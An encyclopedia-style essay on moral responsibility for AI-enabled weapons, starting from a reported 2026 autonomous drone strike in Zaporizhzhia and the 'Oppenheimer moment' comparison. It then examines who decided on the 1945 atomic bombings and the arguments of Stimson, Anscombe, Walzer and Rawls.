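# Moral responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and the comparison with the atomic bombings

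## What is an AI-enabled weapon, and why is it compared with the atomic bomb?

An AI-enabled weapon is a weapon, or a targeting system that feeds one, that uses artificial intelligence to find, select, recommend or attack targets. Armies already use such systems in war, and governments have been discussing limits on them for about a decade. Much of the argument is about moral responsibility, meaning which person or body can fairly take the blame or credit for a killing in which software plays a part, and must answer for it. People on several sides compare these weapons with the atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

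On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about a dozen kilometres from the front. It hit the wall of a building next door and exploded. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026) reported that day that two people had been killed and nine injured. The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

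Seven weeks after the strike, *The New York Times* published an investigation concluding that no person had chosen the drone's final target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a detailed summary by the Russian news site, describes how Ukrainian specialists believe the weapon works. An operator programs the drone to fly to a chosen place, such as a petrol station. The drone uses stored images of the terrain to stay on course. As it approaches, the software looks for objects it has learned to recognise, in this case probably propane tanks, and steers the drone into one.

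The drones carried cameras but no antennas through which an operator could reach them, and none of the half-dozen or so flying together gave off a radio signal. On its own, this is weak evidence for this account, since a drone without an antenna might be following a pre-set route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. The small computer that investigators found on board, an Nvidia Jetson Orin that costs a few hundred dollars, is stronger evidence. It was unencrypted, so the specialists could read the terrain images and the code, and they said the code showed what kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack.

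Still, the findings come from one side in the war. The newspaper's reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that caused the deaths does not appear in their article. Outlook India (2026) notes that the assessment rests on Ukrainian officials and forensic work, with no public confirmation from Russia. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that if the findings hold, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. The evidence that Russia is testing drones of this type is fairly strong, and somewhat stronger than the evidence about this particular drone.

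### Who or what picks the target

The usual starting point for defining an autonomous weapon is *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross. It defines one as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. After a person switches it on, its sensors measure heat, shape, movement or sound, and the weapon compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. If they match, it attacks. The person who switched it on therefore cannot know in advance which object it will strike, or exactly when and where.

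The Zaporizhzhia drone, as the investigators describe it, fits that definition, though this is arguable. The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target that someone has already defined. A defender of the Russian operators could argue that they had defined the target as the petrol station, and that the software only found the best point to hit. Whether the drone counts as autonomous therefore depends largely on whether "the target" means the site or the tank. The ICRC's reasoning suggests it means the tank, because the operators could not tell which object on the site the drone would dive at. This ambiguity helps explain why diplomats have found the term hard to define.

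The definition also covers some very old weapons. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, described the anti-personnel mine as an early autonomous weapon in an Agence France-Presse interview carried in Boursorama's *Robots tueurs* (2026). It goes off when somebody passes, and whoever laid it cannot know whether that will be a soldier or a child. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. Since mines also kill without a human in the loop and need no AI, that claim can be true only of weapons that use AI to recognise what they attack.

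Many AI-enabled weapons are not autonomous. A decision-support system, for example, is software that recommends targets or actions and leaves the decision to a person. The Israeli army describes its data-processing tools this way. It says that the tools help analysts cross-reference intelligence, and that human analysts identify the targets, authorised officers approve them, and commanders decide whether to strike.

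Soldiers and diplomats often sort weapons by a person's role in the "loop" of finding a target and firing. A person in the loop approves each attack, while a person on the loop supervises and can step in. An out-of-the-loop weapon operates without a person once it is running. These labels have no agreed legal meaning, and the line around supervision is especially blurred. Gisel gives the example of a warship's missile defence, which detects an incoming missile and fires by itself while the crew supervise without approving each shot. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on lethal autonomous weapons, classes the US Navy's Phalanx gun, a defence of this kind, as out of the loop because humans monitor and react so much less well than the machine. The gun fits both descriptions because the crew can intervene in principle but may have too little time to do so.

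| Weapon or system | Who or what picks the target | Does it use AI? | Is it autonomous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Whoever passes sets it off | No | Yes |
| Warship's missile defence | The system, while the crew supervise | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Software that compiles target lists | Software proposes, a person decides | Yes | No |
| Drone with AI guidance on the final approach | The operator | Yes | No |
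| Zaporizhzhia drone, on the investigators' account | Operators chose the station, software the object | Yes | Yes |

In late 2026 most military AI sits in the third and fourth rows of that table. The Israeli army has used AI to compile target lists in Gaza, and both armies in Ukraine fly drones with what Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026) calls "last-mile" capability, in which software steers the drone on its final approach to a target that the operator has picked. Part of the attraction is that the drone no longer needs a link to the operator that could be jammed. Ukraine's defence ministry reported in June that its newest interceptor drones carry out much of the interception of attack drones by themselves, after an operator has selected the target and given the command to engage. In October the ministry announced AI tools,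 built with a NATO centre, that predict drone attacks and help to plan artillery fire. Weapons that select their own targets remain mostly defensive, and militaries typically aim them at missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians, but there are recent exceptions. According to Ukraine, Russia has been testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May, and Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that Ukraine is testing its own systems that select targets in occupied Crimea, so far without reported deaths. No treaty deals specifically with any of these uses of AI, and a United Nations conference in Geneva in November 2026 ended without agreement on an instrument.

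### Responsibility and the rules of attack

Moral and legal responsibility overlap but are not the same. An engineer who conceals a fault in target-recognition software deserves blame even if no law covers what she did, while a commander who orders an attack on a crowded market can stand trial for it. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* says that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions to use force. One reason is that a conviction for a serious crime normally requires *mens rea*, a guilty mind, which a drone does not have. *Warfare* suggests that the person who chose to use the weapon is therefore a better candidate for blame than the weapon, but grants that this may seem unfair when the machine does something nobody could have predicted. Philosophers call the worst case a responsibility gap, meaning a wrongful harm, caused through a machine, for which no human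 can fairly be blamed.

Someone accused of a wrongful killing may offer a justification or an excuse. A justification shows that the act was right. For example, a gunner might shoot down a drone heading for a school, and the debris might injure a farmer. An excuse concedes that the act was wrong but reduces the blame, as it might if the gunner fired on an ambulance because headquarters had wrongly told him it was full of explosives. The difference matters a good deal when judging a defence of the decision to use the atomic bombs in 1945, which could be of either kind.

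Such a defence has to meet the standards set by the law of war. The rule of distinction allows attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage.

A petrol station shows why it is hard for a machine to distinguish military targets from civilian objects. A station is ordinarily a civilian object, and becomes a lawful target only if its use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. The ICRC's position paper singles out objects like this, which are military only because of how they are used, as a poor match for generalised target profiles. Software trained to recognise propane tanks can find one, but the tank's shape doesn't show whether the station fuels army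 lorries or family cars. This limitation does not excuse the operators, who chose the station before the software selected anything and were legally required to judge first whether it was a lawful target.

In AI research, alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with human intentions or values. If a commander sends a drone to destroy fuel tanks at an airbase and it hits the gas bottles behind a canteen because the two look similar on its camera, the drone is misaligned. But a system can follow its operators' intentions and still act against human values. If the operators at Zaporizhzhia wanted to blow up a civilian petrol station, then software that picked out the propane tanks served their intentions well enough, and the wrong was in what they intended.

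### The "Oppenheimer moment"

Mass-casualty weapons, above all nuclear weapons, can kill very large numbers of people in one use. A drone that kills three people is not a mass-casualty weapon, so anyone who compares it to a nuclear weapon must have something other than the size of the explosion in mind.

The best-known version of the comparison comes from Alexander Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister. Opening a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna on 29 April 2024, he said, "This is the Oppenheimer Moment of our generation" (Tirone, 2024, *AI takes center stage in target selection and strikes in Ukraine*). J. Robert Oppenheimer, a physicist, led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb and later argued for international controls on it. Ethik und Militär's *Autonomous weapons systems current international discussions* interprets the remark as a call for binding rules and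 an appeal to political leaders' responsibility. Schallenberg was therefore pointing to the chance to set limits on a technology before it has spread.

More than 1,000 people attended the conference, including officials from 144 countries, according to *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation* (Klare, 2024). Its closing summary repeated the phrase and warned of geopolitical tensions leading "a major scientific breakthrough down a very dangerous path", according to SpaceWar's *Vienna conference urges regulation of AI weapons* (2024). But some of the people in Vienna who wanted limits doubted that the nuclear model would fit. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian official who organised the meeting, said that classical arms control does not work here because it would have to cover a mixture of technologies with both civilian and military uses, not a single weapon. Costa Rica's foreign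 minister, Arnoldo André Tinoco, worried that students with a 3-D printer and basic programming skills could build such weapons, which was not a concern with the atomic bomb in 1945.

Two years later, on 5 June 2026, Baroness Helic, a Conservative peer, used the phrase in a House of Lords debate on AI and human relationships that the Archbishop of Canterbury had secured. Langford's *Autonomous weapons an Oppenheimer moment peer warns* quotes her as saying that the phrase reflects a growing recognition that autonomous weapons may be a threshold "comparable in significance with the advent of nuclear weapons". She added that autonomous systems, unlike nuclear weapons, are "comparatively cheap, scalable and accessible". The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia a month later supports her claim, at least on price, since Nvidia sells the Jetson Orin to students and start-ups. Nvidia does not sell it in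 Russia, but buyers there get it through middlemen.

Helic's deeper worry was that autonomous weapons distance killing from any human sense of responsibility, and so remove conscience, the one thing that might have stopped it. She pointed out that those who wrote the existing law had assumed people would exercise judgement and restraint. She asked who answers when such a system fails and civilians die, and pressed ministers on whether the government was committed to meaningful human control over lethal force. Meaningful human control usually means control strong enough that a weapon's effects follow human reasons and can be traced to a person who understood the system.

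Other speakers in the debate made different historical comparisons. Lord Craig of Radley, a former Chief of the Defence Staff, compared AI with the jet engine, saying that jets had compressed geography and AI is compressing decision-making. Lord Waldegrave, whose speech appears in Parallel Parliament's *House of Lords* (2026), said AI differed from the nuclear revolution because AI began in private companies, with governments trailing behind. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in the AI company DeepMind, had raised a related concern at the Vienna conference, where he said that Silicon Valley's incentives might not match the interests of the rest of humanity.

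People use the comparison with the atomic bomb to make four claims:

- A machine that acted on human values would inherit the human readiness to use weapons of mass destruction.
- Those who build AI-enabled weapons share moral responsibility for what others do with them.
- Weapons of such consequence belong in the hands of elected governments and not of private companies.
- Human beings must keep control over the decision to use lethal force.

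## Who decided to use the atomic bombs in 1945, and can the decision be justified?

All four claims depend on an account of what happened in 1945. Historians who work from the surviving papers describe a decision that many people made in parts, with President Harry Truman deciding rather little. This differs from the most familiar account, in which Truman weighed the atomic bomb against an invasion of Japan and chose the bomb. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), compiled for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, collects the main American and Japanese documents, with notes on how historians have read them.

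### From the target list to the order

Truman became president on 12 April 1945, when Franklin Roosevelt died, and knew almost nothing about the Manhattan Project, the secret programme to build the bomb. On 25 April Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, briefed him for no more than 45 minutes. Groves (1945), in the 23-page *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, predicted that the bomb would help to win the war "more quickly with a saving in American lives and treasure", and wrote that the target had always been Japan. Groves later recalled that Truman kept interrupting and complained that he did not like to read papers. The historian Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, doubts that anyone could have absorbed so much new material in that time.

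The Target Committee (1945), a group of officers and scientists planning for Groves, met on 10 and 11 May in J. Robert Oppenheimer's office at Los Alamos to consider which cities to bomb. One member had looked for important targets in urban areas more than three miles across that a blast could damage effectively and that the air force was unlikely to attack before August. The committee put Kyoto first and Hiroshima second, followed by Yokohama and the arsenal at Kokura. Kyoto had a million inhabitants, and the committee thought that people in an intellectual centre would better appreciate what the weapon meant. Hiroshima had an important army depot, a port of embarkation, and hills that might focus the blast and so destroy a large part of the city. The members agreed that any small, strictly military target should lie within a much larger area that the blast could damage, in case the bomb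 missed.

Stimson chaired a separate body, the Interim Committee, which advised on atomic policy. On 31 May it agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant with many workers, "closely surrounded by workers' houses", and recommended an attack without warning. The historian Barton Bernstein calls this an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing, since the workers' families would be in the houses. Some senior officials had misgivings at the time. On 29 May General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, had suggested hitting a large naval installation first, and warning people to leave any manufacturing district the army meant to bomb afterwards. On 6 June Stimson told Truman that he disliked bombing whole city areas because it hurt America's reputation, and also that he worried such bombing might leave no suitable city for the atomic bomb.

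Stimson removed Kyoto, the old capital, from the target list against Groves's wishes, and Nagasaki took its place, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. On 24 July he told Truman that destroying Kyoto would be a wanton act, and that the bitterness this caused might push the Japanese towards the Russians after the war.

The order went out the next day. According to Burr, the commanders of the army's air forces had asked for written authority, apparently because they did not want responsibility for the first nuclear attack on a city. Groves drafted the text. Marshall and Stimson, who were with Truman at the Potsdam conference in Germany, approved it, and General Thomas Handy signed it in Washington. It directed the air force to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki, and further bombs on the listed cities "as soon as made ready by the project staff",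 so the second bombing did not require a new order.

On the day of the order, Truman wrote in his diary that he had told Stimson to aim the bomb at "military objectives and soldiers and sailors" and to spare women and children.

A B-29 bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. Two days later the Soviet Union declared war on Japan, and on 9 August another crew set out to bomb Kokura but could not, and bombed Nagasaki instead. On 10 August, after receiving a Japanese offer of surrender, Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, recorded him as saying that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible and that he did not like killing "all those kids". Groves had just reported that he could have another bomb ready in about a week. Marshall wrote on the report that nobody was to drop the bomb on Japan without the president's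 express authority.

### The scientists who objected

A committee at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which worked on the bomb's fuel, tried to prevent a surprise attack. James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics, chaired it, and the physicist Leo Szilard was a major contributor. In their June report, they proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. Most of their argument concerned the post-war world. Unless nuclear weapons came under international control, they expected an arms race to begin by the morning after the first demonstration that such weapons existed. They thought other countries would be unlikely to accept such control from a government that had used the weapon first and without warning.

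Stimson's scientific advisers disagreed. Oppenheimer, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence and Enrico Fermi wrote on 16 June as the Science Panel (1945) and recognised an obligation "to use the weapons to help save American lives in the Japanese war". They wanted the government to tell Britain, Russia, France and China about the project before the bomb was used, but they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Officials had also worried that the bomb might fail during a demonstration, or that the Japanese might move prisoners of war into the test area. The Interim Committee endorsed the panel's position on 21 June, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information.

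Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, then broke with the committee's advice. In a memorandum of 27 June he asked for a preliminary warning, to preserve the United States' standing as a great humanitarian nation. Szilard tried again in July with a petition that about 68 project scientists signed. It asked Truman to publish detailed surrender terms before using the bomb, but did not rule out military use. Truman had already left for Potsdam and never saw it.

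The dissenters' case therefore got no further than Stimson's office, where an aide summarised it for him on 26 June. Bard and the Chicago scientists had put in writing, in 1945, several of the objections people raise now, but they had no reliable way to get them to the one person who could cancel the attack.

### How many people died

The exact death toll is unknown because the blast left no trace of many bodies and nobody is sure how many people were in Hiroshima that morning. The bombs killed at least 70,000 people at Hiroshima immediately and at least 39,000 at Nagasaki, according to Burr, and many more died later of radiation sickness and other injuries. History Hit's *How Many People Died in the Hiroshima and Nagasaki Bombings?* reports that surveys of the Hiroshima toll up to 1946 range from about 90,000 to 140,000. A 1998 count that included people who died in later years reached 202,118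 registered deaths. For Nagasaki, The Bulletin's *Nagasaki — 71 years later* (2016) gives 45,000 to 75,000 deaths in the immediate aftermath. The historian Richard Frank puts the combined toll for both cities at between 100,000 and 200,000 and believes that nobody will ever know the true figure.

Incendiary bombs had already killed on the scale of the atomic bombings. In the raid on Tokyo on the night of 9–10 March 1945, American bombers burned nearly 16 square miles of the city. They killed 90,000 people according to Teaching American History's *Minutes of Meetings held at the White House on Monday, June 18* (1945), and more than 100,000 according to an article carried by History News Network, which adds that such raids had burnt down 66 Japanese cities by August. The men choosing atomic targets were choosing from the cities that were left. The earlier raids make it less surprising that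 so few officials thought they were crossing a moral line, though they do not show that bombing Hiroshima was acceptable.

### How much of a decision was it?

Stimson gave the classic account in "The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb", a February 1947 *Harper's* article he wrote to answer growing criticism of the bombings. He described responsible men who carefully considered the alternatives and chose the least bad one.

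Many historians now doubt that anyone made a choice to use the bomb. Bernstein argues that Truman never questioned the assumption, inherited from Roosevelt's administration, that the United States would use the bomb once it had one. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, says that Truman decided not to override existing plans. Groves himself called the president's part "one of noninterference". Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin disagree, arguing that Truman made a real choice between several forms of diplomacy and warfare. There is little evidence to settle the question. When Truman reviewed the invasion plans with his military chiefs on 18 June, the minutes recorded what may have been a discussion of the bomb only as "certain other matters".

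Wellerstein goes further in *What You May Not Know About Truman*, where he says he thinks it more likely than not that Truman believed Hiroshima was a military base. Stimson had argued for sparing Kyoto by stressing how civilian it was, and on this account Truman thought he had chosen a base over a city. He learned otherwise on 8 August, when Stimson showed him the scale of the damage. He also did not know that a second bomb would follow within days. A telegram that Stimson showed him on 24 July listed one bomb "of tested type" for about 6 August and another for about 24 August, but omitted the bomb of a different design that was dropped on Hiroshima. If Wellerstein is right, the halt on 10 August was Truman's first major informed decision about the weapon.

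*Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* calls the book a major contribution, and Truman's diary entry of 25 July fits its argument. Truman wrote the entry for himself and had no audience to mislead. But Wellerstein acknowledges that most scholars read it differently. Bernstein and Frank leave open the possibility that Truman was deceiving himself about what an atomic bomb would do to any target in a city, which he could have done even in a private diary. He also still called Hiroshima a military base in a radio address on 9 August, the day after Stimson briefed him.

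The disagreement affects how much blame the president deserves. If he thought he was bombing soldiers, he has only a partial excuse, because he could have asked what the target was. He had been in office for nearly four months, the papers described the targets as urban areas, and the main thing everyone had told him about the weapon was its power. If the president did not know what the target was, Stimson's article cannot accurately describe how he reasoned. The bombing might still have been justified, because an act can be the least bad one available even if the person responsible never compared it with the alternatives.

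It is hard to say who else decided. Scientists and officers drew up the list of cities, the Interim Committee advised against a warning, and Stimson removed Kyoto. Groves wrote the order, and Handy signed it. The date of the first attack depended on the weather over Japan, and the crew of the second plane went on to Nagasaki, which their instructions listed as an alternative. People took every one of these steps without software, yet it is still difficult to identify who chose to destroy Nagasaki on 9 August. Bernstein and Sherwin think the second attack would not have happened if senior officials had kept close control of the bombs instead of leaving delivery to Groves.

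Truman's defenders have cited this spread of responsibility on his behalf. In 1956 the philosopher Anscombe protested against the University of Oxford's proposal to give him an honorary degree. In *Mr. Truman's Degree*, Anscombe (1956) reported that the speaker for the degree said Truman had not made the bombs by himself or decided without consulting anybody. She thought that this argument would have been poorly received at Nuremberg. Her complaint is a good one, because a person's blame does not shrink just because others share it. If five officials each knowingly approve an attack that any of them could have stopped, each is responsible for the whole attack. The Oxford defence is stronger for people who knew only part of the plan and had no reason to guess the rest.

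### Stimson's argument from the lesser evil

Stimson called the destruction of the two cities the "least abhorrent choice". His case can be set out like this:

1. The United States was entitled to insist on a surrender that ended Japan's power to make war.
2. Every way of getting that surrender would kill a great many people.
3. The atomic bombs would kill fewer people than any other way.
4. When every open course will kill many people, it is right to take the one that kills fewest.
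5. So it was right to use the bombs.

This argument is a justification rather than an excuse because it concludes that the act was right. Most of the public debate has been about the third premise, which nobody can assess without specifying the alternatives. Three are often proposed. The rough calculations below use 150,000 deaths for the bombs, the middle of Frank's range.

The army planned to invade Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands, on 1 November 1945, and the island of Honshu the following spring. Stimson wrote in 1947 that this might have caused more than a million American casualties, including the wounded and missing. Most wartime estimates were much lower. Marshall told Truman on 18 June that casualties in the first 30 days on Kyushu should not exceed those on Luzon in the Philippines, where the Americans had lost 31,000 killed, wounded and missing. That month the Joint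 War Plans Committee, which worked for the military chiefs, estimated that about 40,000 Americans would die if the army had to take both southern Kyushu and the plain around Tokyo.

The 40,000 American deaths avoided do not by themselves outweigh the 150,000 deaths the bombs caused. But the Japanese had lost about 156,000 men killed or captured on Luzon, and few had surrendered. A campaign of that size on Kyushu would have killed about as many people as the two bombs, not counting civilians or the fighting on Honshu. So even moderate estimates favour the bombs over an invasion, provided that Japanese soldiers' lives count the same as everyone else's. Kuznick, in *The Decision to Risk the Future*, observes that Japanese and other Asian lives played little if any part in the wartime calculations and that defenders of the bombings began to cite them only recently. He also shows that claims of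 lives saved have grown, citing a member of the crew that bombed Nagasaki who in 1995 credited the attack with saving six million. Kuznick's point about the wartime calculations counts against the planners' motives, but the deaths in an invasion would have been just as real whether or not the planners cared about them.

Instead of using the atomic bombs, the United States could have kept blockading Japan's food and fuel and burning its cities with ordinary bombs. The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by 1 November, without atomic bombs, a Soviet attack or an invasion. The people who wrote it had an interest in showing what ordinary bombing could do, so the dates may be too early. If the war had ended on 1 November, it would still have lasted another twelve weeks. According to Atomic Archive, the air force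 planned to eliminate all major Japanese cities by January. No other fire raid killed nearly as many people as the one on Tokyo, but twelve weeks of raids and hunger could easily have killed as many as the atomic bombs did.

People were also dying under Japanese occupation in China and South-East Asia, at a rate the historian Robert Newman estimated at upwards of 250,000 a month. If that is even roughly right, some 700,000 people outside Japan would have died during twelve weeks of blockade, and the bombs were much the lesser evil. The result changes if the Soviet attack would have ended the war quickly by itself. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, a historian who has worked on Japanese sources, argues that the Soviet invasion, not the two bombs, changed the direction of Japanese diplomacy. Frank calls the invasion significant but not decisive. If Japan had surrendered two weeks later without the bombs,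 about 115,000 more people would have died at Newman's rate, which is too close to the toll of the bombs to be confident either way.

**Modified surrender terms.** The Allies demanded unconditional surrender, and Japanese leaders feared this would mean losing the emperor. In June, Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state and a former ambassador to Tokyo, urged Truman to say that Japan could keep him. Grew, Stimson and the navy secretary, James Forrestal, met on 26 June as the Committee of Three (1945) and broadly approved the tone of Stimson's draft warning to Japan. The draft declaration that reached Truman promised that Japan could keep the emperor. James Byrnes, the new secretary of state, was already inclined to reject that promise, and the Potsdam Declaration of 26 July omitted it.

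This option is attractive because the first bomb was not yet ready, so making the offer need not have delayed anything. If Japan refused, Truman could still have used the bomb. If the offer had a one-in-ten chance of acceptance, it would have saved 15,000 lives on average just by making the bombs unnecessary.

The chance that an offer would have brought surrender may have been even lower. Herbert Bix, Hirohito's biographer, thinks Japan probably would not have surrendered. Shigenori Togo, the foreign minister, was asking Moscow to mediate, but intercepted cables show that his ambassador there was in despair because Tokyo could not decide on any terms. On the night of 9 August, after both bombs and the Soviet attack, military leaders were still holding out for four conditions, including no occupation. An offer might also have done harm. General George Lincoln, an army planner, feared that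 softer wording would invite bargaining and prolong the war. If it had created a one-in-ten chance of another month of war, the expected toll at Newman's rate of 250,000 deaths a month would have been 25,000 lives, more than the offer would have been expected to save.

These sums are crude, and nobody can check the probabilities, but they show how much the conclusion depends on which alternative the bombings are compared with. Stimson's premise is strong if the alternative was an invasion, quite strong if it was a long blockade, and weak or undecidable if it was a few weeks of waiting combined with a clear promise about the emperor. In his memoirs, published a year after the article, Stimson acknowledged that the United States might have prolonged the war by being slow to state its position. The Americans eventually accepted a surrender that left the emperor on his throne.

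The bombing of Nagasaki also needs its own justification. Anyone who defends it as a lesser evil has to show that it achieved something that Hiroshima and the Soviet attack had not. Robert Maddox, who defends the bombings, says that without the second bomb Japanese hardliners could have explained the first explosion away. Togo had told the cabinet after Hiroshima that it was time to surrender, but the army wanted to wait until it knew what had happened there. Nagasaki was bombed three days after Hiroshima, which left the government very little time to find out.

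### Anscombe on killing as a means

Anscombe was willing to grant Stimson his figures. "Given the conditions", she agreed, the bombs probably saved a huge number of lives. She thought this left the main question untouched. Her argument against the bombings has no step at which anyone counts:

1. To choose to kill innocent people as a means to one's ends is always murder.
2. Most of the people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki were innocent.
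3. The United States chose to kill them as a means of making Japan surrender.
4. So the bombings were murder, however many lives they saved.

She used "innocent" to mean people who are neither fighting nor supplying the fighters with the means to fight, whether or not they are blameless. A conscript who hates the war may be attacked, even while asleep, because of his role, but a farmer may not be, even though soldiers will eat his wheat. By this standard, munitions workers were legitimate targets, but their children were not.

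The third premise rests on the principle of double effect, which distinguishes what a person intends from what a person only foresees. An act that has a bad effect may be permissible if the act is not wrong in itself, the agent does not intend the bad effect as an end or a means, and the good at stake is serious enough to warrant it. Applying this to bombing, Anscombe wrote that an air force that attacks dockyards and arms factories as carefully as it can will certainly kill some innocent people, but she did not call that murder. She added that carelessness about who might die can turn such an attack into murder. So can choosing a target that includes large numbers of innocent people, because their deaths can't then be called accidental.

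One way to judge an attack is to ask whether it would have failed in its purpose if the civilians had escaped. A raid on a dockyard would not have failed, because its purpose is to destroy the cranes and ships, but the planners' own words suggest that the attack on Hiroshima would have. The Target Committee wanted the greatest possible psychological effect on Japan and an opening attack spectacular enough for the whole world to recognise the weapon's importance. It gave Hiroshima's depot and port as reasons for choosing the city, so the article on History News Network goes too far in claiming that nobody on the committee pretended that the city had military significance. But the members wanted to destroy much of the city and did not design the attack around the depot.

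A defender can still say that the planners intended to destroy a city, not to kill its people, since destroying an empty Hiroshima might have shocked Japan's leaders just as much. This reply is a problem for double effect, because a clever enough description can make almost any death look like a side effect. Here, the decision not to give a warning weakens the reply. Officials had several reasons for surprise, such as fear that the Japanese would shoot down the plane, but anyone who wanted to destroy only the buildings would have tried harder to get the people out.

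*Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder* (Stuchlik, 2024) describes the charge against Truman as one of authorising mass murder. Anscombe did not know about Truman's July 1945 diary, which came to light only after his death and complicates the charge. If Truman sincerely believed that he had picked a purely military target, he did not choose to kill the innocent as a means, whatever the Target Committee intended. He might still be guilty by Anscombe's other standard, that unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities is enough for murder, because he approved a weapon of unprecedented power without finding out what was at the target.

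Her historical claims are weaker. She wrote that the Japanese wanted to negotiate and that the demand for unconditional surrender was "the root of all evil". The cables that historians have read since then confirm that the Japanese wanted to end the war, but not that they made an offer the Allies could have accepted. Her central argument does not depend on these claims, because she would have condemned the bombing even if no negotiation had been possible.

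Many people find that hard to accept. Her opponents at Oxford asked whether she would refuse to boil one baby to save a million people from some frightful disaster. She mostly treated the question with contempt, but her more considered reply was that people who pose such choices have often helped to create them. She argued that the Allies faced a choice between massacre and invasion because they had set themselves an unlimited objective.

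### Supreme emergency

Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, looked for a position between the two in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argued that civilians have a right not to be attacked, and that a government may not override it merely because the expected benefits outweigh the harm. It may do so only in a supreme emergency, when the danger is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, such as the enslavement or extermination of a people. In his view, Britain met both conditions when it stood almost alone against Nazi Germany and could strike back only by bombing German cities. He thought the emergency ended once the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war and Germany was no longer about to win, and that Britain should then have stopped the bombing, although most of the raids on German cities came later.

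In Walzer's view, Japan in August 1945 met neither condition. The United States faced no danger of defeat. Japan's rulers were pursuing a more ordinary kind of conquest than Hitler's, so the United States needed to defeat them but not to overthrow their whole system of government. If total victory required killing hundreds of thousands of people, the Americans were obliged to settle for less. He wrote that they owed the Japanese people "an experiment in negotiation".

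A critic could fairly object to Walzer's picture of Japan because people in occupied Chinese provinces faced an imminent and horrifying danger, and a negotiated peace might have left intact the army that caused it. Frank reads a July estimate by Allied planners as showing that the Japanese army would accept only terms that let Japan's military rise again. Walzer can answer that this gave the Allies a reason to keep fighting Japan's soldiers, who were doing the killing, but did not justify burning the inhabitants of Hiroshima. That answer is sound but incomplete, because it means accepting more deaths in China, which Walzer's phrase about negotiation tends to obscure.

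The American political philosopher John Rawls came to a similar conclusion in his 1995 essay "Fifty Years after Hiroshima". He had served as an infantryman in the Pacific, among the troops the bombs were supposed to save. He argued that a just war aims at a lasting peace with the present enemy. A democracy at war must therefore distinguish three groups: the enemy's leaders, who are responsible for the war, its soldiers, and its civilians, who in a state like imperial Japan had little say in it. It must respect the human rights of all three, and may weigh consequences only within those limits. Like Walzer, Rawls allowed an exception for extreme crisis, but he denied that the United States was ever in one during the war with Japan. He considered both the fire-bombing of Japanese cities and the bombing of Hiroshima great wrongs.

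Rawls put more weight than Walzer on the duties of political leaders. For Rawls, a statesman thinks about the next generation, not just the next election, and must not let wartime hatred determine how the country treats an enemy it will one day live with in peace. Truman failed to meet that standard because he made no serious attempt to end the war by other means. Stimson partly met it, because he considered the post-war peace when he spared Kyoto, but he then approved an attack on another city.

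### Answering for a justified killing

Even if Stimson was right that the bombs were the lesser evil, Truman could still be guilty of a moral wrong on the view Walzer defended in a 1973 essay on what he called the problem of dirty hands. Walzer imagined a politician who orders the torture of a captured rebel leader because the man knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings around the city. He thought that this might be the right order to give, and that the politician would still be guilty of a moral crime. A good person in his position would feel the guilt, and ideally the public would have some way to punish him.

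The obvious objection is that if torture was the best thing to do, guilt is a mistake, or at most a useful habit that stops politicians from torturing people too easily. Walzer replies that the tortured man still has the right the politician overrode. Similarly, a child who died at Hiroshima had done nothing to lose her protection from attack, so she would have had a complaint against Truman even if the bombing saved a million other lives.

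Walzer did not need the idea to judge Truman, because he thought the bombing was unjustified and the guilt therefore ordinary. Anscombe had no use for it either, since she held that nothing can justify murder. The idea matters most for people who defend the bombings, because it allows them to hold that Truman was right and also that he owed something to the dead and the survivors.

It is less clear how a leader should be held to account. Walzer's example was Arthur Harris, who directed the British bombing of German cities and was the only top commander not to receive a peerage after the war. Walzer saw this as Britain's clumsy way of dissociating itself from what it had asked Harris to do. Truman, by contrast, received the honorary degree, and no court or inquiry ever asked him to account for Hiroshima.

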